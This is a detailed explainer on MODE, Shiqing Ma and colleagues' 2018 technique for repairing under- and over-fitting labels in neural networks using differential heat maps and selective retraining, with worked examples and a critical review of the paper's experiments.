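# MODE: Shiqing Ma's method for debugging neural networks by comparing internal states and selecting training data

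## The problem MODE addresses and the research it grew from

MODE is a technique for repairing a neural network that classifies one category of input badly, such as one that reads handwritten digits but often gets 5s wrong. Shiqing Ma, then a doctoral student at Purdue University, published it in November 2018 with four Purdue colleagues: Yingqi Liu, Wen-Chuan Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Ananth Grama. They presented it at ESEC/FSE, a software-engineering conference. The idea comes from software debugging, where a programmer finds out where a failing run goes wrong before fixing the fault. MODE similarly compares the features inside a network that drive right and wrong answers, then picks extra training examples to correct the difference.

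### Classifiers and their accuracy

A classifier takes an input, such as a small image of a handwritten digit, and outputs one label from a fixed list, in this case 0 to 9. A neural network does this with layers of numbers. The input layer holds the brightness of each pixel. Each unit, or neuron, in the next layer computes a weighted sum of those brightnesses and applies a simple thresholding function to it. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's values, up to the output layer, which has one neuron per label. The network outputs the label whose neuron has the highest value.

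The layers in between are the hidden layers. As a working simplification, *MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) treats each hidden neuron as representing one feature of the input. These features are fairly primitive in the early layers and more abstract in the later ones (in a face recogniser, perhaps the shape of a nose). The paper adds that engineers usually find it very hard to work out what a particular neuron's feature means.

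Training changes a network's weights but not its layout. An algorithm called backpropagation runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error in the output and calculates a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers repeat this over many batches of examples and passes through the data.

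A trained network's accuracy can be measured separately for each label. Training accuracy for the digit 5 is the share of 5s in the training data that the network labels as 5. Test accuracy is the same share for examples not used in training. If the test data contain 1,000 fives and the network labels 740 of them correctly, its test accuracy for 5 is 74%. The two figures can differ because a network can fit peculiarities of its training examples. Ma and colleagues show a network that had fitted 7s written with a cross-bar and so had trouble with 7s in other handwriting.

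### What counts as a model bug

MODE defines a model as buggy if its test accuracy for some label is lower than the ideal accuracy, which is what the same network structure would reach if its training data perfectly matched the real world. The ideal accuracy may be below 100%, since even people sometimes misrecognise faces.

The MODE paper divides neural network bugs by cause. A structural bug comes from a poor architecture, such as one with too few layers or badly connected neurons. A training bug comes from the training process, typically from biased examples. MODE deals only with training bugs and takes the architecture as given.

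Training bugs follow two patterns. A label has an under-fitting bug when its training accuracy and test accuracy are both at or below some threshold. MODE suggests taking this threshold from similar models, perhaps 90% for face recognition and 60% for language tasks. A label has an over-fitting bug when its training accuracy exceeds its test accuracy by more than a chosen margin. In a face recogniser, a label with 72% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy under-fits, while one with 97% and 75% over-fits.

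The MODE paper's running example of a buggy label is 5, which the network wrongly assigns to many images of 6s. But the paper's formula calculates the accuracy of a label using only images that truly belong to it, so these mistakes lower the accuracy of 6 and don't affect the accuracy of 5. The formula and the example therefore describe two different faults, though a network may well have both.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can compute the ideal accuracy, because nobody has the full distribution of real-world data. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and settle for a practical rule: "we consider any improvement on the test score a meaningful bug fix". This makes the definition very permissive. If more data raises a label's accuracy from 97% by half a point, the label had a bug, but a label stuck at 74% may have none if the task is hard and the architecture can do no better. An engineer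 can only find out by trying a repair. Since more data often helps a network anyway, a rise in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the repair corrected a specific defect or simply trained the network further. It is more useful to compare the repair with other ways of spending the same effort, and Ma and colleagues do judge a fix partly by the resources it needs, such as extra training time.

### What MODE borrows from debugging

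The authors draw on three practices that programmers use on ordinary code. A toy program from Jones, Harrold and Stasko, in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, can illustrate all of them. It takes three numbers, x, y and z, and should print the middle one. Its fault is on line 7, which runs when x is at least y but less than z. There the program should store x as the answer, but it stores y. Six tests exercise the program, and one fails:

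| x, y, z | Correct answer | Program prints | Reaches line 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | no |
| 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | no |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | yes |

One practice is to compare the state of a failing run, meaning the values of its variables, with the state of a similar run that passes. The passing test 3, 3, 5 and the failing test 2, 1, 3 go through exactly the same lines, and just after line 7 the stored answer equals y in both. Copying y instead of x does no harm in the passing run, where both are 3, but it gives the wrong answer in the failing run, where x is 2 and y is 1. Real programs have far too many variables to inspect by eye. *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, by Zeller, automated the comparison with delta debugging, an algorithm that reruns altered versions of the program to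 narrow down which differences in state matter for the failure. *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, by Cleve and Zeller, extended the search to the moments in a run when new variables begin to cause the failure.

Fault localisation identifies which lines of a program to suspect. Jones and colleagues score each line by dividing the percentage of passing tests that run it by the sum of that percentage and the percentage of failing tests that run it. The lower the score, the more suspicious the line. One of the five passing tests (20%) and the only failing test (100%) run line 7, so it scores 20/120, or about 0.17. Line 6, the check just before it, scores 0.29, and lines that every test runs score 0.5, so line 7 is the most suspicious of these. The Debugging Book, an online textbook, cautions that such a correlation is only a hint and that the suspicious line need not contain the defect.

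The next step is regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken anything. After correcting line 7, the programmer should first run the two tests that reach it, since the change cannot affect the other four. Selecting tests this way saves a lot of time when programs are large and test suites are slow.

MODE has a counterpart for each practice. Neurons take the place of variables, and features that matter more for wrong answers than for right ones take the place of suspicious lines. New training examples take the place of tests, and MODE selects them by how strongly they show those features.

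The analogy with debugging a program fails at the repair. The programmer fixes the bug by replacing y with x on line 7. In a network, Ma and colleagues argue, a misbehaviour usually involves many neurons, and engineers cannot read what those neurons mean, so they cannot usefully patch individual weights. In their view, the only way to fix a model bug is to supply more training data, though other researchers have since tried to edit weights directly. The diagnosis is also somewhat less certain, because an engineer who suspects a neuron has to retrain the network and see whether accuracy improves, whereas a programmer can confirm the mistake by reading line 7.

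Ma and colleagues argue that if engineers simply add the misclassified examples to the training data, the network will tend to over-fit them. They compare this to giving a struggling student the same problem repeatedly, until the student has memorised the answer but kept the misconception. The usual alternative in 2018 was to add many new examples, often synthetic ones from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces lookalikes of real data. Ma and colleagues object that engineers added all the generated images, or a random selection, without diagnosing why the network failed.

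### From tracing attacks to debugging models

Ma came to this problem from computer security. Ma's early research was on provenance, the record of where something in a computer system came from and what influenced it. Purdue University's *Cybersecurity Researchers Win USENIX Distinguished Paper Award* (2017) names Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu as Ma's doctoral advisers. Zhang, a co-author of MODE, had worked on debugging for years, and the MODE paper cites Zhang's 2003 and 2006 research on tracing which program statements affect a value and on locating faults.

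When an employee clicks a link in a phishing email, the browser may download malware that sends a secret to a stranger. An investigator would then want to trace the theft back to the email. *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) combines two existing methods for doing this, logging and tainting. Logging records every relevant event, which can fill gigabytes a day. Tainting attaches a tag to each source of data and passes the tag along with the data, which preserves the origins of the stolen secret but not its history. ProTracer passes tags along while data move inside a program, and writes a log entry only when the program changes a file or sends something out. It produced about 13 megabytes of log a day, less than 1.28% of what an earlier system needed.

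Long-running programs pose a further problem, since a browser may visit hundreds of pages in a session and a naive tracer will treat each one as a possible cause of every later download. *MPI* (August 2017), by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, lets developers mark the data structures that correspond to meaningful tasks, such as the tabs in Firefox, so that the log keeps the tasks separate. In one simulated attack, an earlier method produced a graph with thousands of nodes from five minutes of browsing across 11 tabs, because it treated each scroll or mouse movement as a separate unit. Ma's dissertation, *Effective and Efficient Computation System Provenance Tracking*, presents ProTracer, MPI and a later technique for neural networks as parts of one effort.

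This research moved into machine learning in September 2017 with *LAMP* (Ma, Aafer and colleagues, 2017), which dealt with algorithms that work on graphs, or networks of linked items. The main example was PageRank, which gives an item a high score if other high-scoring items link to it. Identifying which inputs influenced a given output is nearly useless here, because scores spread through the whole graph. When the team tagged inputs in the old way on a graph of 1,000 web pages, the average output depended on 723 of them after ten rounds. LAMP therefore measures how much each input mattered by computing a derivative, the change in the output per small change in the input. Across the team's data sets, 87% to 96% of the derivatives were below one millionth.

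One case shows what this was good for. The team ranked accounts on Weibo, the Chinese social network, and found an unknown account called Yangqi in the top 50, although it had fewer than 200 followers. The version of PageRank they used computes the score of an account *u* as

$$PR(u) = \frac{1-d}{|V|} + d\sum_j PR(j)\,\frac{k_j}{c_j}$$

where *d* is a constant, |*V*| is the number of accounts, *k<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of the link from follower *j* to *u*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the total weight of all of *j*'s outgoing links. Normally the fraction is a share, and cannot exceed 1. LAMP's derivatives showed that Yangqi's score hung almost entirely on one follower, Qing Fei, who was also unpopular. On inspection, many of Qing Fei's other links had negative weights. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the link to Yangqi weighs 10 and the others add up to −9. The total is then 1, the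 "share" is 10, and Yangqi receives ten times Qing Fei's score.

The negative weights came from how other researchers had prepared the data. They had multiplied a follower's comments and retweets by a badly chosen constant, then subtracted the number of tweets the follower ignored. With a better constant, Yangqi dropped to a rank that fitted its obscurity.

LAMP located the fault, and people found the cause and repaired it by hand. The same happened with a filter for spam comments on YouTube, where LAMP showed that the filter gave words it had never seen a default score too low to mark them as suspicious. The team raised the default and removed very common words. The filter then caught 724 of 737 spam comments, up from 523, and false alarms fell from 2,026 to 23 out of 4,928. The team could make these repairs because the filter's numbers were scores for particular words, which anyone can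 read. The weights of a neural network can't be read this way. Ma had by then also worked on attacks against neural networks. *Trojaning attack on neural networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, February 2018) showed how to retrain a finished network so that it misbehaves only on inputs carrying a chosen trigger.

Ma and colleagues decided against reusing LAMP's derivatives in MODE, even though training a network produces gradients anyway, because they distinguish sensitivity from importance. They define sensitivity locally, as how much the output changes when a weight moves slightly from its present value. Importance is a global measure of how much a feature influences whether the network chooses the label. They point out that the features that make up the stroke of a 1 are important for recognising a 1, yet small changes to the corresponding weights may hardly affect the classification.

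For example, suppose a label's score comes entirely from one feature, with strength 1 and weight 8, and the standard sigmoid function turns that score into a probability of 0.9997. Raising the weight to 8.1 changes the probability by only about 0.00003, but removing the feature lowers it to 0.5. The derivative is close to zero because the feature has already raised the score to a point where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

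LAMP's derivatives concern inputs, not weights, and according to the LAMP paper they are a poor guide where the slope of an output function changes quickly. They still worked well for the graph algorithms the team tested, as expected where derivatives vary slowly. When the team changed inputs by 10% and reran the algorithms, the results closely matched the predictions. For neural networks, MODE instead measures importance using the weights of a new output layer trained directly on the features of one hidden layer.

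## How MODE repairs a model, step by step

MODE starts with a trained network, its training data and new labelled examples. The new examples may come from a GAN, fresh data collection or a bug-fixing set, which is labelled data that the engineer held back from the original training. The engineer first diagnoses the buggy label and picks a hidden layer to examine. MODE then makes heat maps of that layer, subtracts one from another, and uses the difference to choose new examples for retraining.

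### Diagnosing the label

A label under-fits if its training and test accuracy are both at or below a threshold, θ, and over-fits if its training accuracy exceeds its test accuracy by more than a margin, γ. The diagnosis determines how MODE searches for the layer and which heat maps it subtracts.

It does so because under-fitting and over-fitting require different training examples. Ma and colleagues attribute under-fitting to examples that are too diverse and noisy, so that the network either misses the features that distinguish the label or connects them too weakly to the output. An under-fitted label therefore needs clear examples with many of those features, while an over-fitted label needs more varied examples. In the crossed-7s case, the network's heat map for 7 reflected only the handwriting style with the bar. A well-trained network whose training data included more ways of writing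 the digit produced a visibly different map.

A label can meet both rules or neither. With θ at 90% and γ at 10 points, a label with 85% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy has both bugs, while one with 95% and 88% has neither. Ma and colleagues don't give a rule for such cases. In their main experiments, they didn't use the thresholds. For each network, they took the label with the lowest training and test accuracy as the under-fitting bug, and the label with good training accuracy but the lowest test accuracy as the over-fitting bug.

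### Choosing the target layer

MODE analyses the neurons in one hidden layer, called the target layer. Features close to the input are often too general. For example, a detector for a short vertical edge helps with many digits, so retraining it has little specific effect on the buggy digit. Close to the output, many neurons may each contribute a little to the fault, with none standing out. MODE therefore looks for the depth at which accuracy levels off.

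To measure how useful a layer's features are, MODE builds a feature model. It copies the network from the input up to that layer, freezes the copied weights and adds a new output layer with the same labels. It then trains this model on the original training data. Only the new output layer changes, so training takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. The feature model's accuracy shows how well a simple classifier can do with that layer's features. Alain and Bengio (2016) had already used this technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compared it to placing thermometers at different points in a network.

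MODE compares the results of successive feature models using the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how far two probability distributions are from overlapping completely. Nielsen and Boltz (2010), in *The Burbea-Rao and Bhattacharyya centroids*, derive it from a coefficient that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. For a list of possible outcomes, with probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* in one distribution and *q<sub>i</sub>* in the other, the distance is

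$$B(p,q) = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The sum is the coefficient, so identical distributions have a distance of 0.

Suppose the feature models for layers 1, 2 and 3 classify 70%, 90% and 91% of the test images correctly, with "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes. The coefficient between layers 1 and 2 is √(0.7 × 0.9) + √(0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.967, which gives a distance of 0.034. The distance between layers 2 and 3 is 0.00015. If the engineer counts layers as similar when their distance is at most 0.001, the search stops at layer 3.

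Which layer to target is less clear. In their prose, Ma and colleagues choose the first layer whose accuracy barely differs from the previously analysed layer's, which would be layer 3. Their pseudocode returns the layer before that, layer 2. The pseudocode fits their purpose better, since accuracy has already plateaued at layer 2. They also don't specify which distributions they compare. Comparing right and wrong predictions is the simplest choice, but an engineer could instead compare the shares of images that receive each label, or look only at the buggy label, as Stipnieks and Busch do in *Debugging* (2020), a set of university lecture slides.

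For an under-fitting bug, MODE searches forward from the input for the point where accuracy plateaus and new examples could still enrich the features. For an over-fitting bug, it searches backward from the output for the point where test accuracy begins to decline, which can happen when a model has too many layers and the later features fit the training data too closely. Ma and colleagues give pseudocode only for the forward search and describe the backward search as similar.

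Some networks have no clear plateau. Alain and Bengio attached their classifiers to 16 successive blocks of ResNet-50, a large network for recognising objects in photographs. The error fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, but between the second block and the third it fell only from 89% to 88%. With the threshold of 0.001 used above, MODE's forward search would stop there and choose the second block, whose features classify only 11% of the images correctly. This may matter less in small networks. The networks on which Ma and colleagues report detailed tests of their layer choice had only five layers.

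The search can also take a lot of memory and time. The first layers of another image classifier, Inception v3, have a few million features each, and Alain and Bengio found that the weights of one added classifier could fill several gigabytes. They suggest using a random subset of the features or pooling neighbouring ones. In *mode_nn_debugging*, an attempt to replicate MODE, the programmer fabriceyhc calls layer selection "extremely time intensive" and includes a comparison that skips it.

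### Turning weights into heat maps

Once MODE has a target layer, it reuses that layer's feature model. The feature model's new output layer connects every neuron in the target layer directly to every label, so each connection's weight can measure how important the neuron is for that label. MODE scales these weights to between −1 and 1. If three neurons connect to the label 1 with weights of 3, −1.5 and 0, dividing by the largest gives the heat map (1, −0.5, 0). The presence of the first feature counts strongly for a 1, that of the second counts against it, and the third doesn't matter.

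When a heat map is drawn as a picture, positive values are red, negative values are blue and values near zero are white. In the map that Ma and colleagues show for the digit 1, the red area roughly follows the stroke and the blue area covers the space around it. People can read these pictures only for layers whose neurons keep the layout of the original image. For other layers the heat map is a list of numbers, which MODE can still use in its calculations.

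To scale the weights, the engineer can divide each label's weights by that label's own largest weight or by the largest weight in the whole layer. The two methods give different maps, which matters later when MODE subtracts one label's map from another's.

A more serious gap is that Ma and colleagues don't explain how they compute a separate map for each group of images, saying only that they use the images in that group. For the label 1, MODE needs one map for 1s that the network labels correctly, another for other digits that it wrongly labels 1, and a third for 1s that it labels as something else. But the output weights are the same for every image, so they yield only one map for the label 1.

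Stipnieks and Busch fill the gap by averaging the value of each neuron in the target layer over all the images in a group, then scaling the averages to between −1 and 1. This gives the separate maps that the rest of the procedure needs, but the values now measure how strongly a feature is present in a group of images. A feature can be present in all of them without influencing the network's choice. Subtraction removes part of this problem, because a neuron that is equally active in both groups cancels out.

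Someone rebuilding MODE could instead multiply each average by the neuron's output weight, which would account for both presence and influence. They could also compute relevance separately for each image. *HUDD*, a later debugging tool (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022), does this using layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing algorithm that scores each neuron in a layer for its part in one particular output.

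### Subtracting the maps

MODE uses three differential heat maps. In the formulas below, *l* is the buggy label and *k* is any other label. Neuron *i* has the value *C<sub>l</sub>*(*i*) in the map for images correctly labelled *l*, *M<sub>l</sub>*(*i*) in the map for images wrongly labelled *l*, and *W<sub>l,k</sub>*(*i*) in the map for images of *l* that the network labelled *k*.

For an under-fitting bug, MODE first looks for features that are unique to the label:

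$$DHCI_l(i) = C_l(i) - C_k(i), \text{ using the } k \text{ that gives the smallest absolute difference}$$

Suppose a neuron has a value of 0.8 for 1s, 0.7 for 7s and −0.4 for 2s. The value for 1s differs from the other two by 0.1 and 1.2, and MODE keeps the smaller difference, 0.1. The feature separates 1s from 2s well, but it is nearly as important for 7s as for 1s. Taking the smallest difference ensures that a feature scores highly only if it distinguishes the label from every other label. MODE should then prefer images in which such features are strong.

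The other map for under-fitting bugs identifies features that lead the network to assign the label wrongly:

$$DHMI_l(i) = M_l(i) - C_l(i)$$

A large positive value marks a faulty feature, one that matters more when the network answers *l* wrongly than when it answers *l* correctly. A value near zero means the feature matters about equally in both cases.

Neither map uses the label's images that the network misclassified, even though only those errors lower the label's test accuracy. DHMI could still improve accuracy on the buggy label indirectly, by helping the network learn better what a 1 looks like.

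MODE does use the missed images for an over-fitting bug, because they show what the training data lacked:

$$DHWI_l(i) = W_{l,k}(i) - C_l(i), \text{ using the } k \text{ that gives } W_{l,k}(i) \text{ the largest absolute value}$$

Suppose a neuron has a value of 0.6 for 0s that the network labelled 8, 0.2 for 0s that it labelled 6, and −0.1 for 0s that it labelled correctly. MODE subtracts −0.1 from 0.6 to get 0.7. The neuron's feature is strong in some of the mislabelled 0s, but the network doesn't yet use it to recognise 0s, so images with this feature are worth adding to the training data.

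Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a network that had learned from small 0s and mistook large ones for other digits, such as 8. The positive values in the differential map marked features of the large 0s, and the negative values marked the features that the network had over-fitted. The map therefore indicated that the network needed larger 0s. (Their text and picture label this map DHMI in places, which can confuse a reader trying to follow the formulas.)

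### Scoring the new examples

MODE runs each new image through the feature model up to the target layer, which gives a list of feature values. It then multiplies each value by the corresponding number in the differential map and adds up the results to get the image's score, which is the dot product of the two lists.

The following invented example uses DHMI for the label 1 and three neurons. Candidates A and B are both images of 1s.

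| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for correct 1s | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | |
| Map for images wrongly labelled 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | |
| DHMI (wrong minus correct) | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | |
| Candidate A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| Candidate B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.53 |

The score for A is (0.9 × −0.6) + (0.1 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.1), or −0.45. Neuron 2 is the faulty feature, and B shows it strongly while A hardly does. MODE should therefore select A over B, so that the network learns to recognise a 1 without relying on neuron 2.

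So a low score is good with DHMI, but a high score is good with DHCI and DHWI. Ma and colleagues don't state this. They describe the differential map in general as pointing towards the best way to fix the bug, which suggests that higher is always better. Stipnieks and Busch also keep an image if its score is above a threshold, and with DHMI that rule would select B.

Ma and colleagues also give two different accounts of which images to select. In their introduction, where the network mistakes 6s for 5s, they select images that strongly show the faulty features. In their later example of the digit 1, they select 1s that lack them. Both choices could make sense if the images have different true labels. A correctly labelled 6 that strongly shows the faulty feature would teach the network that the feature isn't evidence for a 5. A 1 with the faulty feature would tend to confirm the network's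 mistaken link between that feature and the label 1. An engineer would therefore need to reverse the ranking depending on whether the candidate image belongs to the buggy label, but the published procedure has no such rule.

The dot product also depends on how strongly an image activates the neurons overall, so a bold pen stroke could produce a more extreme score than a faint one of the same shape. The replication by fabriceyhc includes several alternatives, such as cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on overall strength.

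### Mixing, retraining and checking

MODE retrains the network on three random images for every image it selected, because the network might over-fit the buggy label if retrained only on the selected ones. Ma and colleagues settled on this ratio after finding that too many selected images could lower the final accuracy. They retrained in batches of 2,000 new images, 500 selected and 1,500 random.

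After each batch they tested the network again. They counted the bug as fixed if the accuracy of both the label and the whole network had risen, and the label was no longer "substantially" less accurate than the network, a term they did not define. Otherwise they added another batch, until they reached a limit on images or time.

MODE uses the test set both to make this decision and to choose the layer, although Ma and colleagues intended it only for measuring the network's performance. The final test accuracy may therefore be somewhat too high. An engineer rebuilding MODE would do better to make these choices with a separate validation set.

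In the case of the digit 1, the network initially had a test accuracy of 81% for that label. Other digits, such as 4s and 8s, contributed to the fault when the network labelled them 1. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of retraining it:

| New training data | Test accuracy for 1 |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 81% |
| 500 selected 1s and 1,500 random images | 91% |
| 40,000 generated images, including over 4,000 1s | 87% |
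| All the misclassified images of 1s | 77% |

The fall to 77% supports their warning about training on failures alone. The images MODE selected did not have to be ones the network had misclassified, so they could include a wider range of examples of the digit. The result for generated images shows that adding more images was not enough by itself, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. That would require a run with 2,000 random images from the same source as MODE's.

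It is also unclear what type of bug this is. Ma and colleagues introduce it as under-fitting, but in their results they report the same four accuracies for an over-fitting bug, this time with 20,000 generated images. If the over-fitting label is correct, MODE should have used DHWI to select the images, not the DHMI map they use to illustrate the case.

### What someone rebuilding MODE must decide

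An under-fitting bug has two differential maps, and Ma and colleagues do not explain how to combine them. An engineer could choose half the images with each map, or subtract DHMI from DHCI and rank the images by a single score. With the single score, higher would always be better, but the engineer would still have to decide how to weight the maps. The two methods could select quite different images.

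Ma and colleagues use the symbol α for two unrelated quantities. In the layer search, it is the largest Bhattacharyya distance at which two results count as similar. In the experiments on mixing, it is the share of selected images in a batch, normally 0.25. They give no value for the distance threshold, but 0.25 would be far too high. In the earlier example, an improvement from 70% to 90% produced a distance of 0.034, so a threshold of 0.25 would stop the search before accuracy had levelled off.

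It is also unclear whether MODE adds each new batch to the original training data or continues training the network on the new images alone. Training on the new images alone is faster, but the network may lose some of what it learned before. Fahmy and colleagues state that HUDD starts from the existing weights and retrains on both the original data and the selected images, to protect accuracy on inputs the network already handles well.

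Published code could answer most of these questions. Ma and colleagues cite dnnmode's online repository *buggymodels* for their prototype, but the repository's description mentions only buggy models collected for debugging projects. Fahmy and colleagues reported in 2022 that no tool implementing MODE was available, although Usman, Gopinath and colleagues had run MODE on two digit classifiers for their 2021 paper *NNrepair*. Two teams working only from the published description of MODE could reasonably build versions that choose different layers and images.

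## What the experiments showed and how far they can be trusted

Ma and colleagues tested MODE on 29 networks, most of them collected from GitHub. The main test used 20 of them. Nine classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. Six classified pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, which is the same size, and five classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten kinds of object. Two smaller tests used the other nine networks.

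For the main test, the team trained each network on only 30% of the images. They kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and held back the remaining 50% as the bug-fixing set. They then chose one under-fitting and one over-fitting label in each network, which gave 40 bugs. They compared MODE with two alternatives: retraining on images from GANs, and retraining on the images the network had misclassified. They tried 14 GANs for MNIST, ten for Fashion-MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, and reported only the best result for each bug. The average test accuracies were:

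| | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: buggy label | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: whole network | CIFAR-10: buggy label | CIFAR-10: whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 75% | 85% | 75% | 84% |
| MODE | 93% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Best GAN | 85% | 88% | 74% | 84% |
| Misclassified images | 78% | 85% | 74% | 84% |

MODE raised the accuracy of the buggy label in all 40 cases, by at least nine points. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it took 7 minutes on average, compared with 78 minutes for the best GAN. On CIFAR-10 it took from 6 minutes to 12 hours 40 minutes, depending mainly on the size of the network.

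The elevenfold difference in time mostly reflects the number of images. MODE used 2,000 or 4,000 new images per bug on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while every GAN run there used 20,000 or 40,000, the most the team allowed. At least one of those GAN runs seems to have repaired its network, MNIST-5, raising accuracy on the under-fitted label from 77% to 88% and overall accuracy from 82% to 87%. Ma and colleagues don't report how many images that improvement required, so a GAN repair might sometimes need much less than 78 minutes.

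### Better images or better selection

Before the main test, Ma and colleagues ran a pilot on a network that classified 88% of all digits correctly but only 74% of 5s. They generated 40,000 images with each of 14 GANs and retrained the network on each set. Some of the generated digits were so noisy that people would struggle to read them. Seven sets improved neither overall accuracy nor accuracy on 5s, four improved only overall accuracy, and three improved both. None of those three raised accuracy on 5s to 83%, even after an hour, whereas MODE reached 94% in five minutes.

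This is good evidence against adding GAN images in bulk, at least with the GANs of 2018. It is much weaker evidence for MODE's method of selection, because MODE seems to have had better images to choose from. Ma and colleagues don't state where MODE's images came from in the main test, but they describe the bug-fixing set as reserved for repairs, and that set contains real images. If MODE drew on that set, it used selected real images while the rival method used unselected synthetic ones. As with the digit 1, they didn't run a test with random images from the same source, so the main test can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of using real images.

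They did make that comparison in a smaller test, on three applications for which they had no GANs. One network recognises faces, one detects whether a person is wearing eyeglasses, and one assigns a face to one of eight age groups. MODE and random selection each took 1,000 images from the same held-back data:

| Network and bug | Buggy label: before | MODE | Random | Whole network: before | MODE | Random |
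|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, over-fitting | 65% | 84% | 72% | 76% | 88% | 79% |
| Faces, under-fitting | 64% | 86% | 70% | 72% | 85% | 78% |
| Eyeglasses, over-fitting | 74% | 88% | 77% | 83% | 89% | 84% |
| Eyeglasses, under-fitting | 75% | 83% | 79% | 82% | 88% | 84% |
| Age, over-fitting | 13% | 38% | 33% | 33% | 46% | 32% |
| Age, under-fitting | 11% | 36% | 25% | 25% | 42% | 32% |

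The age results are low partly because the task is hard. Before repair, accuracy on the buggy labels was about the same as guessing, which would give 12.5% with eight age groups. Ma and colleagues also report a more lenient score that accepts a neighbouring age group. By that measure, MODE raised the over-fitted label from 22% to 47%, and random selection raised it to 42%.

Across the six bugs, MODE improved the buggy label by about 19 points on average, while random selection improved it by 9. So roughly half of MODE's improvement would have come from adding any 1,000 real images. The other half is the best estimate the paper offers of how much selection helps on badly performing labels.

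Another test used six networks that were already fairly accurate and had no obviously bad label (the text says five, but the results list six). Here MODE worked repeatedly, each time repairing the label with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy. Both methods drew on GAN images, so the comparison is again between selected and random images from one source. Ma and colleagues report only the accuracy of the whole network:

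| Network | New images | Before | MODE | Random (average of 10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-10 | 2,000 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| MNIST-11 | 2,000 | 93.4% | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| FM-7 (Fashion-MNIST) | 2,000 | 87.6% | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| FM-8 (Fashion-MNIST) | 2,000 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-6 | 4,000 | 87.3% | 93.2% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-7 | 4,000 | 88.4% | 92.8% | 88.2% |

Randomly chosen GAN images gave no improvement on average, while those selected by MODE added between 1 and 6 points. In the main CIFAR-10 test, about 40,000 images from the best of three GANs did not improve the buggy labels. In this experiment, 4,000 generated images selected by MODE improved CIFAR-6 by almost 6 points. If that result holds up, it is the clearest sign that choosing the right images matters.

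MODE did better in all twelve of these comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck. But the comparisons leave out an important control. In the paper's worked example, all the images MODE selects are of the buggy digit, 1. A batch of 2,000 then contains 500 selected 1s plus about 150 more among the random images, whereas a fully random batch contains about 200. The network may improve on 1s because it sees about three times as many of them. To test the heat maps, Ma and colleagues would have needed to compare their 500 selected 1s with 500 random 1s. Extra images of one label could explain part of the gain on that label, but they wouldn't easily explain why the whole network also improved more with MODE, by 4 to 14 points in the test on faces, eyeglasses and age.

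### The layer, the mixture and MNIST-1

Ma and colleagues tested MODE's choice of layer on four networks, MNIST-2 to MNIST-5, two with under-fitting bugs and two with over-fitting bugs. They repaired each network using different layers, and in all four cases the layer MODE chose gave the best test accuracy. They mention similar results on other applications without giving details. They don't compare MODE's search for a layer with a simple rule, such as always using the last hidden layer, so it is unclear how often an engineer needs the search.

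They also varied the share of selected images in each batch and reported the results for MNIST-1. With 5% selected, MODE still repaired the network but needed many more images and much more time. It needed the fewest images with 25% selected. With 45%, results on the buggy label improved quickly at first, but then the network over-fitted and its results got worse, both on that label and overall.

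MNIST-1 is an odd network to use for this, because it probably has no hidden layers. Ma and colleagues list it as having 7,000 parameters and cite a Google tutorial for a network of that size. The tutorial, *TensorFlow, Keras and deep learning, without a PhD*, describes a single layer of neurons as the simplest approach to MNIST. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a network that connects every pixel directly to ten outputs has 7,850 parameters: 7,840 weights and one constant for each output. A fully connected network with a hidden layer could have 7,000 parameters only if that layer had about nine neurons.

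If MNIST-1 has no hidden layer, MODE has no internal features to compare. Its published layer search would find no hidden layers to check and would return the output layer. MODE could still treat the pixels as features, and its heat maps would then look like digits, much like those in the paper. But the repair would not use the hidden states that the debugging analogy depends on. The pilot network appears to be MNIST-1, since both have the same starting accuracies and the same result with MODE. The evidence for the 25% share and the best-known comparison with GANs may therefore both come from a network on which MODE couldn't work as described.

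### Whether the networks simply lacked data

The paper does not discuss threats to validity, but readers can check several against its figures. The most obvious is that the bugs might just be a shortage of data. Ma and colleagues took existing networks, trained them on less than a third of the data, and then repaired them with some of the rest.

They reject this explanation, saying that many repaired networks did better than the same networks trained on the full data set. Their one example is MNIST-1, which reached 92% accuracy when trained on all 60,000 training images and 94% with MODE, using 30% of those images plus 2,000 more. But the 94% is for the buggy label alone. Accuracy across all labels was 93% after the under-fitting repair, one point higher than with the full data set, and 92% after the over-fitting repair, the same as with the full data set. Matching the full data set's accuracy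 with a third of the images would still be a good result.

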